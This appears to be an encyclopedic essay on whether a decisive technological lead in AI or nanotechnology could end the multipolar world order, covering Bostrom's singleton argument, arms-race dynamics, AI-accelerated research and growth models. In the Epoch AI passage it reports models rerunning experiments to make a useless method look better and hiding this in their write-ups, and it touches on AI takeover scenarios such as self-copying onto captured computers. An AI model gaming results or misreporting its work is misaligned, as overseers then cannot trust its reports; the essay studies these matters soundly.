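# Whether a multipolar world order can survive when the first stages of a transformative technology give their developers large advantages

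## The argument and its terms

A multipolar world order has two or more top-level powers, none able to control the others. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so all of recorded history fits that description. Some philosophers and technologists think a technology that benefits its developers long before it is complete could end multipolarity on its own. If the early benefits speed up the remaining work, the first developer may get so far ahead that no rival can resist it. The usual candidates are artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular nanotechnology, the still largely hypothetical use of molecular machines to build things with atomic precision.

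The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the core of the argument in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2006), a note of a few pages written in 2005. He calls a world order with one decision-maker at the top a singleton. He thinks a singleton is a plausible outcome of many scenarios in which one agency gains a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology. Such an agency could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depends. He makes this point in two sentences and refers the reader to *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1980s book on nanotechnology.

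### What a singleton is, and what it is not

The term "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom uses it to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition concerns only the highest level, so below it a singleton may contain as many independent agents with clashing goals as a liberal democracy does.

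The definition of a singleton does not require it to be permanent. Bostrom thinks one *might* be perpetually stable once formed, if surveillance and other security technologies develop in its favour. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how advanced AI might change the distribution of power, goes further and treats any established singleton as overwhelmingly likely to last.

A world government can be a singleton, but it is only one of many kinds. Another would be a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went unnoticed. Bostrom gives an example of a world government that would not be a singleton: a government of the whole Earth with independent space colonies within reach. A weak world government would not be one either, because it could not put down a challenge from a strong member.

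By the definition above, the world order of the 1990s was multipolar, with one very strong member. The United States had no military equal, and scholars of international relations often call the period unipolar. But Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that the United States could not remove, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 against American wishes, and no American president could tax China or redraw its borders. American planners were already thinking about "peer competitors" that might appear later. The Cold War order, which the same scholars call bipolar, was also multipolar by this definition.

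A lead in technology is far less than hegemony, and there are two ways to measure it. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The ratio lead is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. The same time lead gives a larger ratio lead when capability grows faster. A two-year lead makes the leader four times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 256 times as capable if it doubles every three months.

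A lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage when it is large enough to allow complete world domination. That phrase comes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014); his 2006 note uses "decisive lead" and "decisive technological advantage". The advantage is decisive whether or not its holder uses it. If one power could subdue all the others but chooses not to, the others continue to run their own affairs only because it lets them. The order is then no longer multipolar, but it is not clearly a singleton until that power starts to act as the highest authority.

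A singleton can also form without any leader pulling ahead. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to accept the same basic values, and Bostrom would then count the values and everyone who holds them as one "agency" in a broad sense. A moral code might spread because it tells its followers to favour one another, so that joining benefits people once enough others have joined and can check who complies. Governments might build a singleton on purpose, perhaps after a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) also counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. A multipolar order could therefore end by treaty, so rejecting the argument from technological leads does not show that the order will last.

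### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, sets out parts of the singleton idea without using the term. He suggests that advanced civilisations may all converge on the same ends, or that the future may contain a small number of "tracks" that a civilisation is unlikely to leave once it is on one. His illustration, which he admits is somewhat ludicrous, is a religion whose adherents use new technologies such as drugs and brain implants to hold their strongholds and win converts. The strategy works better as the religion grows stronger, until the religion dominates the Earth. The example already describes a compounding lead, one that feeds back into further progress, although the leader is a religion rather than a laboratory.

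The technological version appeared in August 1997 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. The thread was about protection against "grey goo", self-replicating machines that run out of control and consume the biosphere. Bostrom objected that another participant seemed to presuppose that "the first nanopower won't obtain world dominion", an assumption he found very dubious. Mark Grant (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, replied by imagining the same sentence posted to a mailing list in 1937 about nuclear weapons and in 1337 about gunpowder.

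The definition of a singleton took longer to settle. In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) called it "a power which does not face any external competition", constrained only by physical nature and by standards it sets for itself. Two months later, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) was "still looking for a really good definition" and was mainly sure that it need not have a single mind.

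*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines a singleton in close to the final wording, saying that one exists where there is only one independent agent on the highest level of organisation. Bostrom uses the word there in an argument about controlling evolution. Elsewhere, the paper discusses technological leads without using the word. In one scenario, a human mind copied onto a computer improves itself until it far outclasses everyone else. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The 2006 note explicitly connects the word "singleton" with technological leads.

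### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The early, incomplete stages of the technology give their developer large advantages.
2. Those advantages speed up the developer's further work on the technology.
3. The developer's lead therefore becomes decisive before any rival catches up.
4. The developer can use a decisive lead to keep its rivals down, and will do so.

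If all four hold, a singleton replaces the multipolar order.

The passage in the 2006 note covers only the first half of premise 4, that an agency with a decisive lead *could* hold the others back. It does not explain how an agency would get such a lead, as premises 1 to 3 do. The participants in the 1997 thread argued mostly about those three premises, and two of their objections are still central.

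One objection is that the technology will mature slowly. *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (Bostrom 1997) quotes Carl Feynman, who doubted that engineers would jump straight from primitive devices to advanced ones. Every plan he knew of for the first assembler, a machine that builds structures from molecular parts, led to something far from the stiff, diamond-like devices of mature nanotechnology. Engineers would use that first machine to make a slightly better one, and so on. This is compatible with premises 1 and 2, since each generation is useful and helps to produce the next. But it threatens premise 3, because if there are many generations and each takes years, followers may develop the technology while the leader's advantage is still modest.

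Much then depends on what delays the work. Bostrom suggested that design was fairly tractable and that the real shortage was of molecular tools. *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997), another message in the thread, argues that, in that case, people who had prepared designs in advance could implement many of them as soon as the tools arrived. It adds that as technology advances and design cycles shorten, a fixed gap in calendar time becomes a larger technological gap, which is again the relation between time leads and ratio leads. Feynman thought design was the hard part. Bostrom (1997), in a later *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, quotes Feynman's estimate that the smallest self-reproducing device would need about a million bits of information, roughly as much as a car embodies. Feynman used the history of the car to gauge how long such a design takes.

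The other objection, which directly challenges premise 3, is that no single developer holds the relevant knowledge. Bostrom had argued that if everyone works equally hard, whoever starts with an advantage should reach the goal first. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997), a pseudonymous participant called The Low Golden Willow replied that this treats the laboratories as isolated. Those behind the leader can collaborate, and together they may apply more brainpower than the leader can.

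Shared knowledge undermines premise 2 as well, because early advantages widen a lead only if they speed up the leader's work more than everyone else's. For AI, *Paths to singleton* says the outcome depends on what developers do with their improvements. If the most profitable course is to sell each advance as soon as it is marketable, competitors with money can buy it and the outcome tends to be multipolar. If much of the progress stays inside the project that made it, the leader may at some point turn all its capacity to improving itself and outpace the rest. In 2002, Bostrom himself imagined a case in which all but the last few steps of the research were in the open literature when the first assembler was built, and he expected other laboratories to follow soon.

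Because some of those followers might release a replicator that destroyed the biosphere, he argued that a powerful nation or a coalition should stop the technology from spreading until defences existed, by force if persuasion failed. This bears on premise 4, because it means a leader might suppress its rivals out of fear of what they would do with the technology, even if it had no wish to rule them.

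Bostrom (1997) stated the motive more plainly in *Goo prophylaxis: consensus*, listing as a point of near agreement that a nanotech power able to eliminate its competition, or prevent it from arising, would gain more than it lost by doing so, unless ethical motives held it back. The usual reason for doubting this is that the conqueror would lose too much. *Paths to singleton* explains the restraint of today's strong powers that way, and adds that a victim's most valuable possession is often the victim's own person, which conquest tends to waste. Replying to Grant in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) thought nanotechnology would remove the first obstacle, because the stronger side could eliminate the weaker and then easily repair its own war damage. An AI that could copy itself onto captured computers might remove the second obstacle.

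Grant argued from history that a balance of power soon forms whenever several groups can develop a new technology. He said that people who feared gunpowder or the atomic bomb would let someone take over the world turned out to be wrong. These few cases suggest this pattern but don't establish it. Grant also conceded that the present situation differs in that one group might already be strong enough to prevent competing research, and Bostrom replied that this was one of the main reasons for his own view.

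Refuting premise 3 would not show that the multipolar order is safe. The message on design cycles uses Drexler's image of two men pointing guns at each other's heads, whose situation is balanced but not stable. To show that a balance is stable, one must also argue that neither side would gain by striking first.

### Why it matters which order results

Bostrom told the list that he had discussed what was likely to happen, not "what would be nicest if it happened". He addresses the second question in his 2006 note, where he holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

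The case in favour is that many independent powers may be unable to coordinate to stop things they would all like to stop. His first example is arms races. In the 2002 paper he reports an argument that nanotechnology would make them worse than nuclear weapons did, because each rival would have a strong incentive both to build up its arsenal and to strike first. Another example is a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for. The economist Robin Hanson's model predicts this outcome if there is no singleton.

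His most developed example, from the 2004 paper, concerns evolution. In it, the most competitive agents in some future economy are those that give up everything people value, such as play, love and perhaps consciousness. A country could tax those agents and subsidise the others, but it would then produce less than countries that did not. Selection would then act among countries, and those with the policy would have to drop it or dwindle. Only an agency with no outside competitors could keep such a policy going. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out this course of evolution.

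The first argument against a singleton is that a bad one would ruin the whole civilisation. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and foreign inventions and examples eventually reach it. A bad singleton would have no outside world to provide such help. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* counts a stable and repressive world government among the existential risks, those that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He also mentions more ordinary drawbacks, such as extra layers of bureaucracy, and the danger of the transition itself if one group tries to impose a singleton by force on opponents who still have significant power. Trying to prevent a singleton can also have drawbacks and risks.

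These considerations apply more to some routes to a singleton than to others. Bostrom writes that a singleton could prevent one state, group or individual from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. He notes that gaining and using such an advantage might itself produce a singleton, and that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. The four-premise argument leads to the singleton that comes from winning the race. In 2002 Bostrom warned that if the winning technology were a superintelligence that arose suddenly, the resulting world might reflect only the idiosyncratic values of the superintelligence's owners or designers.

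## What an unfinished technology gives its first developer

Premise 1, that the early stages of a technology give their developer large advantages, is false of many technologies. Some have a threshold, and yield almost nothing until the developer crosses it, then a great deal at once. A bridge that stops nine-tenths of the way across a river carries no traffic, and an atomic bomb with too little fissile material does not go off. Other technologies are graded, meaning that they are useful at every stage. The first electronic computers filled a room and managed a few thousand additions a second, yet armies and census offices wanted them, and people have bought nearly every improvement since.

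If a technology is useful only past a threshold, a developer gains nothing it can use from being ahead before that point. Its lead cannot help it do the remaining work, and someone has to fund years of research from other income. The first developer may still gain enormously when it reaches the threshold, but then premise 1 is about what happens afterwards. A graded technology brings returns early, but they are modest at first, and its products show rivals what is possible while the leader is still not far ahead.

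### Three kinds of early payoff

An unfinished technology can give its developer military power, income, or better tools for developing the technology further. A rifle gives military power but does not help anyone design a better rifle, though selling rifles brings in money that can pay designers. A lathe is a tool for further development, since it can cut the parts of a more precise lathe.

Only the tools speed up development directly. Income helps if the developer reinvests it and can buy whatever the work is short of. Rivals can also match income more easily than the other payoffs, since a rich state or a company with patient investors can spend money from other sources.

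Military power helps research the least, although a state could use it to seize resources or stop a rival's work. But if the first useful stage is already enough to defeat every rival, premise 2 is unnecessary, because the leader has no need to finish the technology. Writers on nanotechnology have taken that possibility seriously.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The central technology in Drexler's account is the assembler, which would hold reactive molecules in position and make them bond where the design requires. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of machines that copy themselves, the assembler would use physical force to supply any energy a reaction needed, whereas conventional chemistry works with molecules in solution. The survey quotes Drexler's remark that assemblers could "expand their own toolkits by assembling new tools", although he did not think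 they could build everything that could exist.

An assembler would therefore provide all three payoffs, since it could make weapons, goods for sale, and parts for a better assembler. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler calls its arrival the assembler breakthrough and warns that a state that achieved it could build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. He thought this more dangerous than a lead in nuclear weapons because molecular machines could be used to seize and govern territory as well as to destroy, which is all bombs can do. So he cared a great deal about who would be the "leading force" in the technology when the breakthrough came.

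In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference, the physicist Mark Gubrud describes how a short head start could become a large military advantage. He supposes that a mature assembler system could copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. The copies would build a second layer of production machinery, which would build the weapons, and the whole process might take a day. Each generation of copying that a rival missed would put it behind by another factor of roughly two. At fifteen minutes a generation, a rival that started an hour late would face sixteen times as much hardware as it had, and after a three-hour delay it would face about four thousand times as much.

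Those ratios would not last, because growth slows once each side begins to run out of matter and energy. Gubrud thinks this could happen within hours, and a late starter with similar resources would then catch up if it had survived. He also expects early systems to be slower, to use more energy and to need special feedstocks and facilities such as vats of fluid. So his most dramatic figures apply to a late stage of the technology, not the early stage that premise 1 is about.

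These figures also describe production. Copying an assembler adds hardware but doesn't improve the design. Whether a leader with many assemblers would *develop* the technology faster depends on whether engineers are short of tools or short of designs. Bostrom and Feynman disagreed about this in 1997.

Gubrud did not expect nanotechnology to produce a singleton. He thought no country was likely to get far enough ahead to disarm all its rivals, though he accepted that a country with such a lead could do so, perhaps with few casualties. One reason was that the work costs much more the earlier a country attempts it. The United States would have to spend a great deal to gain a few years, and countries that could not afford a crash programme might still develop the technology soon after. He also thought nuclear weapons would go on deterring attack until nanosystems were highly refined, and that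 early nanosystems would probably be especially sensitive to radiation.

He added that without a threat like the one that drove the American atomic bomb project, nanotechnology research would need immediate payoffs to justify its funding, and its budget would depend on the size of the industry it created. That industry would probably grow up in several countries at once. This bears directly on premise 1, because early rewards attract competitors as well as helping the leader.

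Gubrud feared a confrontation between rough equals. If a small head start in a build-up gives a large advantage, each side has reason to start first, and a weaker side has reason to start in secret. Once built, the opposing forces would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, where nobody owns the territory. As their numbers grew, the machines would be closer together and attacks would take less time. A side that struck everywhere at once could destroy much of the other's force before a warning spread through it. Swarms of tiny sensors would find missile submarines, which had steadied the Cold War because no one could find them. Gubrud considers the fear that a rival might gain a decisive lead the strongest reason to expect an arms race, even if no one ever gains one.

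The strong claims about nanotechnology are untested because they all concern what would happen after someone built an assembler. Gubrud wrote that there was no race to build one because no one was even close, and nobody has built one since. Some scientists doubt that anyone can; the chemist Richard Smalley argued as much in 2001. Microscopes can push single atoms around a surface, but far too slowly for manufacturing. Companies that sell nanotechnology today mostly sell fine particles, coatings and improved materials, which earn money but don't give their makers anything like an assembler.

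### AI as a tool for AI research

AI is a graded technology, and its unfinished versions already benefit their developers in all three ways. Customers buy access to them. They have obvious military uses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. Unfinished versions also help their developers build the next one.

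That help is easiest to see in programming. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality. In March the company polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

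OpenAI, its main American rival, reports a similar pattern. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running code as it goes. OpenAI also judged that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies sell the tools they describe, but it would be hard to explain numbers this large as salesmanship alone.

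The gains are largest where a computer can score the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another trial, AI agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

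Agents have done much worse at research without a scoring rule. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that data have drifted from what a model for tabular data expects. The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

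Reviewers gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments almost unaided, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they could not fix. They also began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept to the same direction. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

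Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

The research group Epoch AI tried a different design. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

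Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments so that chance would make a useless method look better, and they played this down or left it out in their write-ups. A person therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time automation was supposed to save. Two newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still fell short of it. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as having one. The test covered only one invention, so the percentages could be quite different for another.

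These results will soon be out of date. Anthropic reports that the length of task models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, and the laboratories have already replaced the models used in both experiments. But later assessments still put models well short of full automation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, rates the model "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found Mythos 5.2, the next model, substantially better on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Google has not reached its own thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research either, according to the Gemini 4 Argon model card cited by FutureSearch (2026).

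### How much partial help speeds up the whole

A tool that makes some steps of research much faster may speed up the research as a whole only slightly. Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and the rest takes as long as before, the total speedup is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). However large *s* becomes, the total speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*).

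| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Total speedup if that share goes 10 times faster | Total speedup if it goes 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Anthropic's figure of 80% is a share of code, not of research time, so it does not belong in the first column. Estimating the share of research time would require a list of everything AI researchers do. Epoch AI has drafted one, with over sixty tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by those categories and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

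OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. A large training run needs the same processors whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents don't explain all of the increase.

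The formula treats the size of the slow part as fixed, but it may change. More code takes more review, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read as fast as Claude writes. That would push the total speedup below the figures in the table. But running more experiments can partly replace good judgement, because a researcher who can try fifty ideas has less need to guess the best one.

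Anthropic relies on something like this second possibility. It argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it also took that share of the time, the limit on the speedup would be above tenfold, and AI could speed up research greatly without learning to choose problems well.

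Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the NeurIPS experiment, disagree. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they expect rapid gains on measurable goals such as efficiency but doubt that these will add up to explosive progress in all areas. They note that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup of the steps that suit AI would barely change the overall pace. The dispute is about how much frontier work consists of improving a known score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

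Even a modest speedup would matter if only the leader had it. A laboratory that works twice as fast as its rival does two years' work in one, so its lead grows by a year every year. But the leading laboratories sell most of what they make, and *Paths to singleton* predicts a multipolar outcome in that case. Anthropic uses new models internally before it releases them, then offers one version for general use and reserves another with fewer safeguards for vetted customers. Once a rival can pay to use the released model, the leader keeps only the advantage it gained before the release.

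## When a head start grows and when it shrinks

Premise 3 requires the leader to pull decisively ahead before any rival catches up. Whether it does depends on how growth works. A leader can stay the same number of years ahead of its rival and become fifty times as strong as it, or stay ahead forever while its advantage in strength shrinks to almost nothing.

### How the two measures come apart

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one's lead stays constant, both as a ratio and in years. If both grow by 3% a year and one produces twice as much as the other, it will go on producing twice as much, and the smaller will always be about 23 years behind.

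Now suppose both growth rates jump to 30% at the same time. The ratio is still two, but the follower needs less than three years to reach the leader's current level. So faster growth alone does not help a leader pull away. In a review of the economic theory of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek found that machines able to do all the work of production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically. If the leader's growth jumped from 3% to 30% one year before the follower's did, the ratio would rise from 2 to about 2.5 during that year, then stay there once both were growing at the same rate.

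A lead compounds if an economy's growth rate depends on its own size. Tom Davidson gives a simple case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Each country's output follows a hyperbola:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a country that doubles its output also doubles its growth rate. In this example, *k* = 0.01, and the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1.

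| Period | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2.0% |

The follower reaches an output of 2, where the leader began, in period 50. From then on it retraces the leader's path, always 50 periods behind. Nothing has held the follower back, and it is growing faster than it did at the start. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's explodes because, as growth accelerates, a 50-period lead amounts to a larger and larger multiple of output. The formula gives the leader infinite output in period 50, so it no longer describes anything real at that point. Some physical limit would slow growth before then.

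If two actors follow the same path at different times, the time lead cannot change, but the ratio of their capabilities can. The ratio rises if the percentage growth rate increases along the path, stays constant if the rate is steady, and falls if the rate declines. Suppose capability equals the square of the years spent on the work. A leader in its second year has 4 and a follower in its first year has 1. Ten years later they have 144 and 121. The leader is still one year ahead, but the ratio has dropped from 4 to about 1.2.

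The absolute difference between them has grown from 3 to 23, so people arguing about leads can easily go wrong if they don't say which measure they mean. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that, once AI does all AI research, any gap between the leader and the others could only grow, and at an accelerating pace. On this view, that is because the pace of progress would then depend solely on how good the best AI systems are at research. In the example with squares, progress also depends only on current capability, and a more capable system improves faster, but the ratio still falls because each further percentage gain takes longer than the last. The ratio can rise only if improvements make the next *percentage* gain come sooner.

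A time lead can also be measured either backwards or forwards. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, measures it backwards as a "calendar lag", the time since the leader was where the follower is now. This lag can be calculated from past events, whereas the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current position has to be forecast. The two measures are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's path at the leader's speed. A follower that copies the leader may cover two years of the leader's work in six months.

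### Why growth might speed up

The case for hyperbolic growth starts with long-run economic history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that world output grew by about 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took thousands of years and the second took about five hundred. A simple curve that fits these estimates reaches infinity in 2047.

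Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke down in the richest countries from about 1880 because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Income per head there has since grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. AI systems that could replace people in both production and research might restore the loop, since a country can turn output into more AI much more readily than into more people.

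The ancient figures are rough and cover the whole world, so they are no evidence that the largest economy pulled away from the others as growth accelerated. In Davidson's example, each country's growth depends only on its own output, and he considers trade and the copying of technology serious objections to applying the example to real countries.

In a more recent paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how much automation it would take to restart the acceleration. Their model includes two feedback loops. Research in each field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research. Diminishing returns work against both loops, because good ideas get harder to find. If the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns, growth becomes superexponential, meaning that its rate keeps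 rising.

Using past data on research productivity, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article on the same work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at only 13% of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. A task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as a task in making final goods, because hardware has shown much weaker diminishing returns than other fields. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

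These low thresholds depend on the model's assumption that a large enough quantity of one task can make up for a shortage of another. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), every task is essential, and the scarcest one limits output. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Weak links limit the whole economy much as Amdahl's law limits research, so even a thousandfold improvement in half the tasks might not quite double production.

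Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data since 1950 and run it forward. Automation produces more ideas, which bring more automation, so growth accelerates, but if AI continues the historical pattern, it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In their extreme case, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Slow acceleration would hardly affect the balance between powers. If the leader grew by 2.5% a year and the follower by 2%, the ratio of their outputs would take about 140 years to double.

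Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important, but argue that AI could take over new tasks fast enough to make up for them. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI can take over the last tasks that still need humans. For AI progress rather than the whole economy, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that one feedback loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for AI improving software, 65% for AI improving chip technology and 80% for AI expanding chip production, which is the loop that needs the most factories.

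Most economists do not expect growth of this kind. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in each group was American growth of 2.5% a year. When asked to imagine that AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists gave a median forecast of 3.5% a year by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey puts their 80% interval at 1% to 7%. Many of the economists pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and to the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

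AI has improved a good deal since the survey closed, but that does not prove the economists wrong. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed less about how fast AI would progress than about how very capable AI would affect the economy. Those effects will not become clear until firms have used better models for some time.

### The RAND model

Davidson's equation includes no flows between the two economies, so the follower can never catch up by learning from the leader. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) puts catch-up and self-reinforcement into the same model to determine which is stronger. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any work people can do. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback widens an initial lead until the follower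 can no longer restore the balance, so a large head start alone does not qualify.

The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, Δ*x*, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, Δ*z*, measures how much more AI labour the leader has put to work in its economy. The hardware gap, Δ*h*, measures the leader's advantage in chips, data centres and energy. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, 2.3 means ten times as much and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

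Each gap changes according to its own equation:

Change in Δ*x* per year = φ + λx · Δ*x* + β · (the smaller of Δ*z* and Δ*h*)

Change in Δ*z* per year = ξ + ρ · Δ*x* + λz · Δ*z* − τ · (the excess of Δ*z* over Δ*h*, if any)

Change in Δ*h* per year = ψ + μ · Δ*y* + λh · Δ*h*

The last equation contains a fourth gap, Δ*y*, in income per head. Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, Δ*y* equals Δ*x* + Δ*z*. If they respond slowly, the income gap starts at 70% of that sum and approaches it over some years.

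| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of a technology gap on itself: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Rate at which a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Rate at which a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
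| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How strongly higher income turns into new hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Each of the three λs is the rate at which one gap would change if the others did not exist. A λx of −0.14 means that a technology gap would halve in about five years as the follower learned and copied. The other terms describe how a lead in one area adds to a lead in another. A leader with better AI finds more uses for it (ρ), using it produces data that improve it further (β), and the income pays for more data centres (μ). β acts on the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps because the leader can't use AI that it has no chips to run.

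After a chosen period of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months the head-start terms fade. What happens next depends entirely on the feedback.

### The two conditions for divergence

Take first a leader with plenty of hardware, and suppose that λx and λz are both negative, so that each gap would close if left alone. The technology gap keeps growing only if learning from deployment outweighs catch-up, which requires Δ*z*/Δ*x* to be greater than |λx|/β. The deployment gap keeps growing only if better technology outweighs its own tendency to close, which requires Δ*z*/Δ*x* to be less than ρ/|λz|. Some value can satisfy both requirements only if |λx|/β is smaller than ρ/|λz|, and that is the same as

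β · ρ > λx · λz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The lead grows if the leader learns from use, and expands use, faster than the follower catches up, even if the leader's AI does not improve itself and knowledge constantly leaks to the follower. If λx is positive, the product on the right is negative, so the condition always holds.

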